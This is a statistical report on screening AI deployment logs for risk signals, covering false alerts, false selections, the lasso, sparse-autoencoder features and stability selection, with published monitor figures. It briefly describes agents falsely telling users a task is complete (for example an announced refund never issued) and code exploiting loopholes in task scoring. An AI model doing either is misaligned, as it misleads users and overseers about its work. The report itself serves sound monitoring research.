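# Stability selection and false alarms in screening AI deployment logs for risk signals

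## What does it mean to screen deployment logs for risk signals, and where do false alarms come from?

Organisations that run AI systems log what those systems do and search the logs for signs of misuse or malfunction. Much of this work is monitoring, in which software checks each new log entry and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Before anyone can build a monitor, someone has to find out which measurable properties of an entry are associated with harm. Screening means testing many such properties at once, often hundreds or thousands, and keeping the few that seem informative.

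Some properties will look informative by chance, and stability selection is a statistical method for limiting how many of these are selected. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) introduced it as an addition to existing selection methods. It runs one of those methods on many random halves of the data, keeps the properties that are selected repeatedly, and, under certain assumptions, limits the expected number of false selections. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2018) lists uses in gene regulation, genome-wide association studies and ecology. No published system for monitoring deployed AI appears to use it, so any case for applying it to logs has to rest on the mathematics and on results from those other fields.

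### Logs and candidate signals

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" to mean any record that an AI system generates in use. A log can include the user's messages and instructions, the model's replies, its written-out reasoning, its tool calls (requests to run an outside program such as a web browser or a code interpreter), the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of autonomous agents to also record the parameters and outcomes of each action, along with plans the agent rejected. In practice, operators don't keep everything, and a screen can examine only the records they retain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for logging that is compatible with privacy and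 scale and has a stated retention policy.

A candidate signal is a measurable property of log entries that might indicate misuse or malfunction. It can be as simple as a keyword count or as complex as the output of a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations while the model generates text. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in single messages, in whole transcripts and across populations of transcripts. They also describe a weak signal. To measure how often models refused cybersecurity tasks, they searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others because models word refusals in many different ways.

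A single classifier score, computed at every message, yields several candidate signals: its maximum over the conversation, its average, its final value and its largest jump between messages. With a few dozen classifiers, plus tool-error counts and keyword lists, a screen commonly has a thousand candidates.

### Where the label comes from

To learn whether a candidate signal is associated with harm, the team needs some conversations already labeled as harmful or harmless. These labels may be wrong. They usually come from people, another model, or an incident that someone later confirmed.

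Human reviewers disagree, and for subjective features such as harmfulness, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters, who ideally don't see the output of the tool being tested. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting an agent's unethical acts from its earlier steps, measured agreement between two annotators using Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The average was 0.46, and the figure for cybersecurity was 0.36. Those annotators had a harder job than most log reviewers because they saw only the steps before anything openly wrong happened, but their disagreement is still a reason not to treat one reviewer's verdict as fact.

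Using a language model as the judge is cheaper. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a language model split each conversation into chunks and applied a fixed set of policy questions to each one. Where an answer was uncertain, the process moved to narrower questions or followed both branches. A chunk received a label only if every reachable branch led to the same verdict. This keeps doubtful labels out of the data, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases, so a signal may perform better on the labelled chunks than it would on all traffic. Another problem is that a candidate signal that measures whatever the judge responds to will predict the judge's labels very well, whether or not it predicts harm.

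Confirmed incidents are the strongest evidence of harm, but they are rare and come late, and a conversation with no reported incident may still have been harmful.

Whoever supplies the label, the team has to decide whether "harmful" describes the request or the outcome. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline. Those alerts are false alarms only if the label describes the outcome.

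### False alerts

People use "false alarm" for two different errors. A false alert is an error about one log entry, in which a monitor flags a harmless conversation. A false selection occurs when the screen keeps a candidate signal that carries no information about harm.

False alerts come mostly from the low base rate of harmful conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A million conversations would produce these counts:

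| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful, is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Better recall hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, raises precision to about 47%. Prevalence matters just as much. *PreAct-Bench* does the same calculation for a setting in which 8% of queries are malicious, where a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate reaches a precision of 44%.

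Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) revived it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* because he thought the field had forgotten it. He used a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour, at which one analyst would need about 840 hours to read the 10,089 alerts in the table.

Erbacher also found that published papers define "false alarm rate" in incompatible ways. Some divide the number of false alerts by the number of harmless entries, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does for monitors built on language models. Others divide it by the total number of alerts. For the monitor in the table, the first definition gives 1% and the second gives 99.1%.

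It also matters whether false alarms are counted per message or per conversation, because longer sessions give a monitor more chances to raise one. A false alarm rate of 1% per message is therefore far worse than 1% per conversation. Alfano and colleagues set their final thresholds by the share of whole benign sessions flagged, because a single false flag can interrupt a session.

### False selections

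False selections come from multiplicity, the testing of many candidates at once. The simplest screen compares each candidate's values in harmful and harmless conversations and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the candidate had nothing to do with harm. A screen at the 5% level keeps every candidate whose p-value is 0.05 or less, so an uninformative candidate passes about one time in twenty. If all 1,000 candidates are uninformative, the expected number of false selections is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

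That figure holds even when the candidates are correlated, because expectations add up under any form of dependence. But dependence changes how much the number of false selections varies between screens. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007), in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries*, simulated tests on 1,255 genes and found that a correlation of 0.4 between every pair made the standard deviation of the number of discoveries about five times as large. With correlated candidates, one screen can therefore produce a handful of false selections and another can produce hundreds, even though the average is the same. A bigger log makes weak but real signals easier to detect, but uninformative candidates still pass at a rate of 5%.

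*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) repeats a story about false alarms that the statistician John Tukey used to tell. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5.

False selections should be stopped during screening because they are hard to notice in an alert queue. Suppose the monitor from the table, which uses a real signal, runs beside one that uses an uninformative signal and also flags 1% of traffic. The second monitor flags about 10,000 conversations in a million and catches one harmful conversation by chance. False alerts make up 99.1% of the first monitor's queue and 99.99% of the second's. An analyst reading 12 alerts an hour would find a harmful conversation about every nine hours in the first queue and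 about every 830 hours in the second. Raising the alert threshold can improve the first monitor but not the second, because an uninformative score is no higher for harmful conversations than for harmless ones.

### Three ways to count false selections

Let R be the number of signals a screen retains and V the number of those that are false selections. The team cannot observe V, but a method can limit it on average over repetitions of the screen. The table gives the three usual measures, with their values when all 1,000 candidates are uninformative and the team tests each at the 5% level.

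| Error rate | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-family error rate | E(V), the expected number of false selections | 50 |
| Family-wise error rate | P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one | practically 1, if the tests are independent |
| False discovery rate | E(V/R), the expected share of retained signals that are false, with V/R taken as 0 when R = 0 | practically 1, if the tests are independent |

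*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) gives the family-wise error rate for m independent tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)^m. With 100 tests at the 5% level, this rate exceeds 0.99. When every candidate is uninformative, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate because everything the screen retains is false.

The three measures always fall in the same order. The share V/R can never exceed 1, and it is 0 when V is 0, so it is at most the indicator that equals 1 if V ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. That indicator is in turn at most V. Taking averages gives

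false discovery rate ≤ family-wise error rate ≤ per-family error rate.

A method that holds E(V) below 0.05 therefore holds the other two below 0.05 as well, at the price of missing more real signals.

Which error measure a team should limit depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rosenblatt recommends family-wise control where a single false finding is unacceptable, as with a new diagnostic test for patients, and control of the false discovery rate or a related measure where some errors are tolerable if they come with many true findings. Neither case fits a team that screens logs and can investigate only a few signals. The team can tolerate a false selection, which wastes one investigation, but staffing fixes the number of investigations it can do.

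For such a team the per-family error rate seems the natural choice because, like the team's budget, it is measured in signals. If the team can follow up ten signals a week and accepts that one may be false, the expected number of false signals, E(V), should be at most 1. A false discovery rate of 10% is not equivalent, because it permits about 20 false signals when 200 are retained. The proportion of false discoveries also varies more in short lists, where one false discovery changes it more than in a long list, as Ramdas (2026) points out in *The stable false discovery rate*. A screen that retains nothing in nine weeks out of ten, and one false signal in the tenth, has a false discovery rate of exactly 10%, even though every signal the team sees is false.

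Gordon and colleagues make a similar argument for gene studies. They note that a limit on E(V), the expected number of false positives, need not be a small probability and may exceed 1, and that an expected 0.6 false positives among 40,000 hypotheses is still a strict standard. Hofner and colleagues suggest a limit between α and mα, where m is the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates and α = 0.05, the limit could range from 0.05, which also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, to 50, which amounts to no correction for multiple testing.

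A limit on E(V) does not limit the share of retained signals that are false. If the screen retains two signals under E(V) ≤ 1, one of them may well be false. None of the three measures counts the real signals that a screen misses. A team looking for a rare and very damaging kind of misuse might reasonably accept a higher E(V) to miss fewer real signals.

### The lasso

Testing candidates one at a time also lets redundant signals through. If five classifiers all measure hostile language, all five pass, although four of them may add nothing to the fifth. Tibshirani (1996) proposed the lasso in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*. The lasso is a regression that considers all candidates together. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the signals and penalizes every weight that is not zero.

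Write yᵢ for the outcome of conversation i, xᵢₖ for the value of signal k in that conversation and βₖ for the weight on signal k. With yᵢ and every signal centred on zero, the lasso picks the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ xᵢₖβₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|.

The left-hand sum measures the prediction error. The right-hand sum is the penalty, which the analyst scales with λ. A signal gets a non-zero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

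A case with one signal shows why the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. Scale the signal so that its squared values sum to 1, and let z be the weight that ordinary regression would give it. The lasso then chooses the weight β that minimises (z − β)² + λ|β|. This β is z moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if z is within λ/2 of zero. With λ = 0.4, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, and a weight of 0.15 becomes 0, so the signal drops out. Ridge regression, which penalises β² instead, shrinks the weights but leaves them all non-zero, so it drops no signals.

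A harmful-or-not label takes only the values 1 and 0, and the usual tool for such outcomes is logistic regression, which models the probability hᵢ that conversation i is harmful through log(hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)) = β₀ + Σₖ xᵢₖβₖ. The lasso version, which Okyere and Nyanney (2026), in *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, set out for breast cancer diagnosis, minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log hᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − hᵢ)] + λ Σₖ |βₖ|.

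They first put all predictors on a common scale. Otherwise, a signal recorded in large units would have small values and need a large weight, so its penalty would be larger only because of the units.

Using the lasso changes what "uninformative" means. When candidates are tested one at a time, a candidate is uninformative if its values have the same distribution in harmful and harmless conversations. With the lasso, a candidate is uninformative if its true weight is zero in a model that includes all the other candidates.

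The lasso makes false selections too. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took data on 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome. They then set the penalty λ by cross-validation, the standard technique of choosing the value that predicts held-out data best. This penalty was too light to exclude all the noise, and the resulting model included 14 of the shuffled genes.

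### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an organisation offers an AI assistant to the public and screens its logs once a week. Each screen uses n reviewed conversations from many accounts, and some accounts contribute more than one. Each conversation has a label, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and software has scored it on the same p = 1,000 candidate signals. The data form a table with n rows, 1,000 columns of scores and one column of labels. The team can investigate about ten retained signals a week and wants the expected number of false selections per screen, E(V), to be at most 1.

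A random sample of traffic would contain too few harmful conversations for any method to learn from. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 would contain half a harmful conversation on average. The team therefore has to look for harmful conversations deliberately, for instance among user reports and existing alerts, and add a sample of ordinary traffic for comparison. Research data are also enriched with harmful conversations. In the study by Alfano and colleagues, 2,828 of the 6,282 test conversations (45%) contained something harmful. Such data can show which signals separate harmful from harmless conversations, but precision measured on them will be far too high. The team must recalculate precision at the true base rate before turning any retained signal into a monitor.

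## How are deployment logs screened today, and what alert numbers have been reported?

Organisations use their deployment logs for monitoring and exploration. In monitoring, a fixed set of tools scores every new entry for known kinds of misuse or malfunction. In exploration, analysts search stored entries for new indicators, and may go through thousands of candidates to find a handful. Most published alert numbers come from monitoring. False selections are a bigger danger in exploration, and the best-documented examples of exploration come from social science, not from AI companies.

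### Monitoring with fixed tools

The simplest monitor is a string search. For agents that run commands on a computer, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for standard error messages such as "command not found". A text classifier learns from labelled examples to score text for one property, such as toxicity. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a log entry and a written policy and returns a verdict. It needs no labelled examples, but every entry requires another model call. Probes need much less computation because they reuse activations that the deployed model has already computed. When Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI ran their probe on a separate graphics processor, the model's output speed fell by 0.6% with 64 users connected at once.

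Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half matching benign behaviour. The share of misbehaviour missed ranged from under 10% to about 70% across models. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alerts (the correlation was −0.54), so part of the difference between judges probably reflects how readily they flag behaviour rather than how well they tell misbehaviour from benign behaviour. When the prompt required a quotation as evidence, judges missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alerts about them.

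Training a monitor on known misbehaviour does little to help it detect unknown kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, which cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of code that exploited loopholes in how a task was scored. A team that relies only on fixed monitors will therefore learn little about misuse it did not anticipate, which is the argument for exploring the logs.

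### What the published alert numbers measure

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues published the most detailed figures, for a probe that detects cyber misuse. They set its alert threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, a trace being the full record of one session. On separate test traces, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign traces. The detection rate is measured per chunk, which is a single request, action or explanation, while the false alarm rate is measured per trace, which can contain dozens of chunks.

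The false-alert rate also depends heavily on the traffic. With the threshold unchanged, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. That is roughly a tenth of the rate on the benign test traces, which included much material close to the boundary between attack and defence. The probe flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity, and caught only 78.7% of the harmful requests in the same test. An operator would need to run the probe on a sample of its own logs before using any of these rates as a forecast for them.

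In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false successes", a type of malfunction rather than misuse. A false success occurs when an agent tells the user that a task is complete but the database shows that it is not, for example when the agent announces a refund it never issued. Advani trained a detector on word counts from recorded customer-service sessions in a public benchmark. At a flag rate of 10%, where the flag rate is the share of all sessions that a monitor sends to a human, the detector caught 72% of false successes (recall), and 50% of the sessions it flagged were false successes (precision).

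The best model judge in the study had a recall of 13% at the same flag rate, and Advani concludes that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same reviewing effort. That comparison is unfair to the judge because Advani tested the judges on a smaller sample with a much higher share of false successes. This share equals flag rate × precision / recall. For the detector's sample, it is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%. For the sample used to test the judge, whose precision was 58%, it is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. If 45% of sessions are false successes, a monitor that flags 10% of sessions cannot find more than 22% of them, even if every flag is correct.

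The AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common false successes are. It is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen false success higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, so random guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. When Advani trained the detector on airline sessions and tested it on retail sessions, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a simpler version of the detector reached between 0.79 and 0.83.

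The largest deployment with public alert counts is OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief Australia, reporting on the company's March 2026 disclosure, the monitor had examined tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

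A thousand alerts in tens of millions of trajectories is at most about one in 10,000, or around 200 a month, few enough for a small team to read. But the count alone doesn't measure the false-alert rate or precision. A monitor could produce the same count by finding nearly all cases of a rare problem or by missing most cases of a common one. Some of the alerts also came from the deliberate tests, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

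| Monitor | Recall | Benign units flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for cyber misuse (Alfano and colleagues) | 93.1% of harmful chunks | 5.44% of test traces; 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | Depends on the base rate |
| Detector of false success (Advani) | 72% of sessions with a false success | About 5.4% of genuine successes, by calculation | 50% when 7% of sessions are false successes |
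| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor (IT Brief Australia) | Unknown from the counts | Unknown from the counts | Unknown from the counts |

Work of this kind produces few false selections because it compares few candidates. Alfano and colleagues compared six probe designs, choosing the settings of the alternatives on validation data and measuring all six on held-out test traces. A team that tests ten worthless monitors at the 5% level should expect 0.5 false selections on average. The number can be larger when a team doesn't know in advance what it is looking for.

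### Searching for patterns nobody has described

Exploration usually starts with summary statistics. Dubois and colleagues recommend counting messages, tokens and errors per transcript, then reading a sample of the outliers. They also suggest asking a language model questions about a collection of transcripts, such as whether an agent always calls its tools in a certain order. Each such question is a candidate signal, and the number of candidates grows quickly. For example, comparing 20 statistics across ten groups of users means making 200 comparisons.

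Much of this searching goes unrecorded. Dubois and colleagues, for example, first noticed the refusals on cybersecurity tasks while inspecting transcripts using "various keywords". They later replaced the keyword search with a language-model scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories of refusal. After checking the scanner against human labels, they widened one category to include agents that gave up by claiming the task was impossible, then checked the new version against the same labels. These steps were sensible, and the refusals were clearly real. With a fainter pattern, though, each abandoned keyword or revised definition would have been another uncounted chance to mistake noise for a finding.

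Clustering sorts conversations into groups without labelled examples. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its assistant. A language model first extracts short descriptions of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. A second model turns a description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, each centred on the average of its members. Language models name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. Analysts can zoom in on a map of the groups and sort or colour them by properties such as language or conversation length.

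An analyst who sorts a few hundred clusters by some property and looks at the top five has in effect compared all of them. Some small clusters will be at the top by luck, because averages over few conversations vary more. The analyst can use the sorted list to get ideas, but needs to test any pattern found there on other conversations.

Privacy rules create the opposite problem by hiding rare misuse. *Clio*'s system removes clusters that contain too few conversations or too few users, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on its privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. If the 100 harmful conversations in a million from the earlier example belonged to three unrelated schemes of about 33 each, a perfect clustering would put each scheme in its own group, and a 50-conversation minimum would remove all three. A less accurate clustering would keep those conversations but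 mix them into larger, harmless groups. The minimum number of users could also remove hundreds of harmful conversations from a single account.

### Regression on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to produce candidates by the thousand. It is a small neural network that re-expresses a text's numerical representation as a list of feature scores, nearly all of them zero. Researchers usually train it on a language model's internal activations, but it also works on embeddings. For an embedding e, the network computes

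z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c)) and ê = W′z + b′,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and W′ and the offsets b, c and b′ to make the reconstruction ê as close as possible to e. Because only k features may be active for any one text, each tends to settle on a recognisable idea, such as a mention of food poisoning.

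Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several comparisons with simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that those comparisons mostly involve known concepts, and that the technique is much more useful for discovering unknown ones. In this report's terms, a probe is the better choice for monitoring and a sparse autoencoder for exploration. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to log screening, researchers looked for features of model responses that predicted which response human raters preferred, and found that raters often preferred toxic ones.

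Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a complete pipeline of this kind, which they call HypotheSAEs. They tested it on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, where the outcomes were clicks, star ratings and the speaker's party. To apply it to logs, a team would replace the text with conversations and the outcome with a harmful-or-harmless label. The pipeline has three steps:

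1. Train a sparse autoencoder with about 1,000 features on embeddings of the texts.
2. Fit a lasso that predicts the outcome from all the features, and adjust the penalty λ until exactly H features have non-zero weights.
3. For each of those H features, show a language model texts that activate it strongly and weakly, and ask for a description of what sets them apart.

The main experiments fixed H, the number of features to retain, at 20 in advance. The search over λ would still return 20 features if someone shuffled the outcomes so that no feature was related to them, so the number retained is not evidence that any feature is related to the outcomes.

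Movva and colleagues took their evidence from a further test, on reserved texts that had played no part in choosing the features. A language model marked which of the 20 descriptions applied to each text, and a regression on all 20 sets of marks measured whether each description helped to predict the outcome. They required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Dividing by 20 instead of 1,000 is valid because the search did not use the reserved texts.

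Of the 60 descriptions across the three datasets, 45 passed, compared with at most 24 for any of the three rival methods. The other 15 may be false selections, where the feature was noise, but a description can also fail because the effect was too small for the reserved sample, because the description overlaps with another in the regression, or because the language model described the feature badly.

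Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that a bad description can do. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(description absent), P(feature inactive)),

where recall and precision measure how well the description and the feature's activity agree. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of conversations and harm is 30 percentage points more common in those than in the rest. If the description also applies to 5% of conversations and agrees with the feature at 90% recall and precision, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The description must then separate harmful from harmless conversations by at least 19 points. For a weaker feature with a gap of 10 points, the same description guarantees nothing.

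When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 descriptions of the Congress speeches instead of 20, the share that were significant fell from 15 of 20 to 33 of 100. Some of that drop is expected, since a longer list contains more near-duplicates and weaker effects. But a team that can investigate ten signals a week would have no use for the 67 descriptions that were not significant.

Setting texts aside for testing is a sound defence, but it leaves less data for each step. Movva and colleagues had enough to reserve 4,400 pairs of headlines, almost a third of the total. If a team with 200 confirmed harmful conversations did the same, it would search with about 133 and test with about 67, and both steps would miss more real signals. The reserved data also can't show whether the search would have chosen the same 20 features from a slightly different set of conversations. If 15 of them pass, the team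 knows that those 15 predict the outcome, but not whether the search happened to leave out another 15 that predict it just as well.

### Ranking features by persistence

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, faced a larger version of the same problem. They wanted features to manipulate in experiments on how people react to text, and they drew them from published sparse autoencoders with 16,000 or 131,000 features each. These autoencoders covered three layers in each of three language models and had more than 800,000 features in total.

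They first discarded features that were constant, that were active in over 70% of the texts, or whose published descriptions mentioned things like punctuation or code. For each remaining feature, they calculated how much its average standardised value differed between the two classes of text, such as civil and uncivil remarks at council meetings. They kept the k features with the largest differences, trying values of k from 16 to 256, and fitted a logistic lasso to those.

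Narrowing 131,000 features to 16 can make noise look very convincing to a reader who sees only those 16. If none of the features were related to the label, about 16 would still have p-values below 0.00012.

Feldman and colleagues noticed that the lasso's weights changed with the number of features they allowed. So they ranked features by "feature persistence", a feature's median position across the regression fits, which puts features with consistently large weights near the top. They then picked by hand the features that were both persistent and clearly relevant to the topic.

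Persistence and stability selection both favor features that are selected repeatedly across fits, but they vary different things between fits. Persistence refits on the same texts with 32, 64 or 128 features. This shows whether a feature's selection depends on which other features are included, but a feature that matches the label by chance in those texts will do so in every fit. Cross-validation folds would help only a little, because with five folds any two training sets share three-quarters of their texts. Stability selection refits on random halves of the data, so a coincidence in one half has a fair chance of being absent from the other. It also links how often a signal must be selected to a limit on E(V), the expected number of false selections. A median rank provides no such limit, but Feldman and colleagues didn't need one because they later tested their chosen features by experiment.

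The features are unstable too. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites findings by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different sets of features. A team that retrained its autoencoder on each half of the data could not tell whether it had selected the same feature twice, because feature 512 would be a different feature each time. It would have to train one autoencoder, freeze it, and repeat only the selection. The result would then apply only to that autoencoder's features, not to concepts another autoencoder might have found.

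Stability selection would fit easily into such a pipeline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that the selection step in HypotheSAEs accepts any statistical model, and uses this to control for background variables that the researcher names. For logs, those might be the user's language or the product they were using, since a feature can predict harm merely because it correlates with one of them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally that anyone who generates many hypotheses should use statistical tests designed for testing many at once.

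### Who reports how many candidates they tried

Readers need to know how many candidate signals were screened to judge the ones that were retained. Suppose a team reports ten signals, each with a p-value below 0.001. If the team started with 1,000 candidates, about one such signal would be expected by chance. With 131,000 candidates, about 131 would be expected, so ten would be surprisingly few.

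| Work | Candidates searched | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | About 1,000 features | 20 per dataset, then tested on reserved texts |
| Feldman and colleagues | 16,000 or 131,000 features per autoencoder | The top 16 to 256, then a hand-picked subset |
| Advani | Up to 30,000 words and word pairs | All of them, as inputs to one detector |
| Dubois and colleagues | Not stated | One refusal scanner with four categories |

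A few useless words among the 30,000 features in Advani's detector do little harm, because the detector is judged by its predictions on unseen tasks. The number of features becomes important when Advani reads the strongest ones as an account of how agents fail, for instance that they look up records repeatedly without changing any. That reading is plausible, but the detector's high AUROC shows only that the features are informative as a group, not that each of the features presented is.

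Dubois and colleagues warn against cherry-picking and call for rigorous statistics, but their seven steps don't include correcting for the number of signals an analyst has tried or recording the ones that led nowhere. OpenAI's published counts are of alerts, not of the indicators its staff considered when they built the monitor. None of the four works in the table uses stability selection.

Candidates are easy to count when software generates them, as with autoencoder features, but much harder to count when people do. On the Congress data, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 for 114,000 training speeches, so an analyst can easily run it again with another label definition or embedding model, and each run adds another thousand candidates. A team that wants to limit false selections has to fix its list of candidates before it looks at the labels, and its count has to include any candidates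 it discarded by eye after looking.

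## How does stability selection choose a few signals from many?

Stability selection fits the lasso to many random halves of the data and counts how often it selects each signal. This shows whether slightly different data would change the selection, which a single fit does not show. Signals that predict harm should be selected in most of the halves, and uninformative ones only in the few where they happen to correlate with harm.

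### The procedure

In the original version by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, the team first picks a base selector, the method it will repeat, which in the running example is the lasso. It also chooses a threshold τ, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, and then follows these steps:

1. Draw half of the sampling units at random, without replacement. A sampling unit is whatever the team treats as one independent observation, here a conversation.
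2. Run the base selector on this half-sample.
3. Record which signals it picks.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 100 times, with a new half-sample each time.
5. For each signal, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of half-samples on which the base selector picked it.
6. Retain every signal whose selection frequency is at least τ.

The lasso in step 2 needs a penalty λ. A simple rule is to start with a penalty so heavy that no signal enters the model, then lower it until a set number of signals, q, have entered. q and τ determine the limit on the expected number of false selections.

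Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, change only how the half-samples are drawn. They randomly split the conversations into two non-overlapping halves, called a complementary pair, and run the base selector on both. They recommend 50 pairs, which again gives 100 half-samples. If the conversations are independent, so are the two halves of a pair. An uninformative signal selected by chance in one half is then no more likely to be selected in the other, and the error bound depends on this.

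In the running example, suppose one week's data contain 5,000 conversations, 200 of them harmful. The team draws 50 complementary pairs and uses the lasso to pick 20 signals on each half-sample. The table shows five of the 1,000 candidates, and all the frequencies are invented.

| Candidate signal | Picks in 100 half-samples | Selection frequency | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe score for malware requests | 97 | 0.97 | Keep | Keep |
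| Number of failed tool calls | 91 | 0.91 | Keep | Keep |
| Average hostile-language score | 74 | 0.74 | Drop | Keep |
| Conversation length | 58 | 0.58 | Drop | Drop |
| Count of the word "urgent" | 12 | 0.12 | Drop | Drop |

20 signals are picked in each half-sample, so the frequencies of all 1,000 signals add up to 20. These five make up 3.32 of that total, and the other 995 average less than 0.02 each, so a typical uninformative signal is far below both thresholds.

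The hostile-language score's frequency of 0.74 estimates its selection probability, the chance that the lasso would pick it on a fresh set of 2,500 conversations. It does not mean that the score has a 74% chance of being a real signal. A weak association can be very consistent, so a signal with a high frequency won't necessarily make a good monitor. A useful signal can also have a low frequency, because near-duplicates may have taken its place in some half-samples.

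Conversation length missed the lower threshold by two picks. With 100 half-samples, a frequency near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05 from the random draws alone, so another run could easily put conversation length above the threshold. The team should fix the number of draws and the random seed before running the screen. Otherwise someone can keep rerunning it until a favourite signal passes.

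### Why halves, and why more of them don't add data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose halves because smaller datasets are quicker to fit and because half-size subsamples behave most like the bootstrap, which imitates fresh data by drawing n units with replacement from the original n. Half is also the largest fraction at which two subsamples can avoid overlapping. Melikechi and Miller (2024) point out in *Integrated path stability selection* that the theory requires half-size subsamples. However, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lasso_stability_path*, a Python function that its developers later marked for removal, used 75% of the data by default. Any two subsamples of that size share at least half of all the conversations, so the proof of the error bound doesn't cover them.

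A simple case shows how the repetition works. Suppose that the base selector tests signals one at a time and picks any whose harmful and harmless averages differ by at least 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% level. Let z be the difference in the full data, measured in standard errors. In a random half, the same measure averages z/√2, because less data means larger standard errors, and it varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1/√2. As the number of draws grows, the selection frequency of a signal with positive z approaches

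Φ(z − 1.96 × √2) = Φ(z − 2.77),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. To reach a frequency of 0.6, a signal needs a z of about 3.03. To reach 0.9, it needs about 4.05. Instead of the 50 in 1,000 uninformative signals that pass a single test, only about 2.5 would reach τ = 0.6 and about 0.05 would reach τ = 0.9.

The formula depends only on z, which the full data have already fixed. Drawing more half-samples measures the same number more precisely, but it can't show whether z was large by luck.

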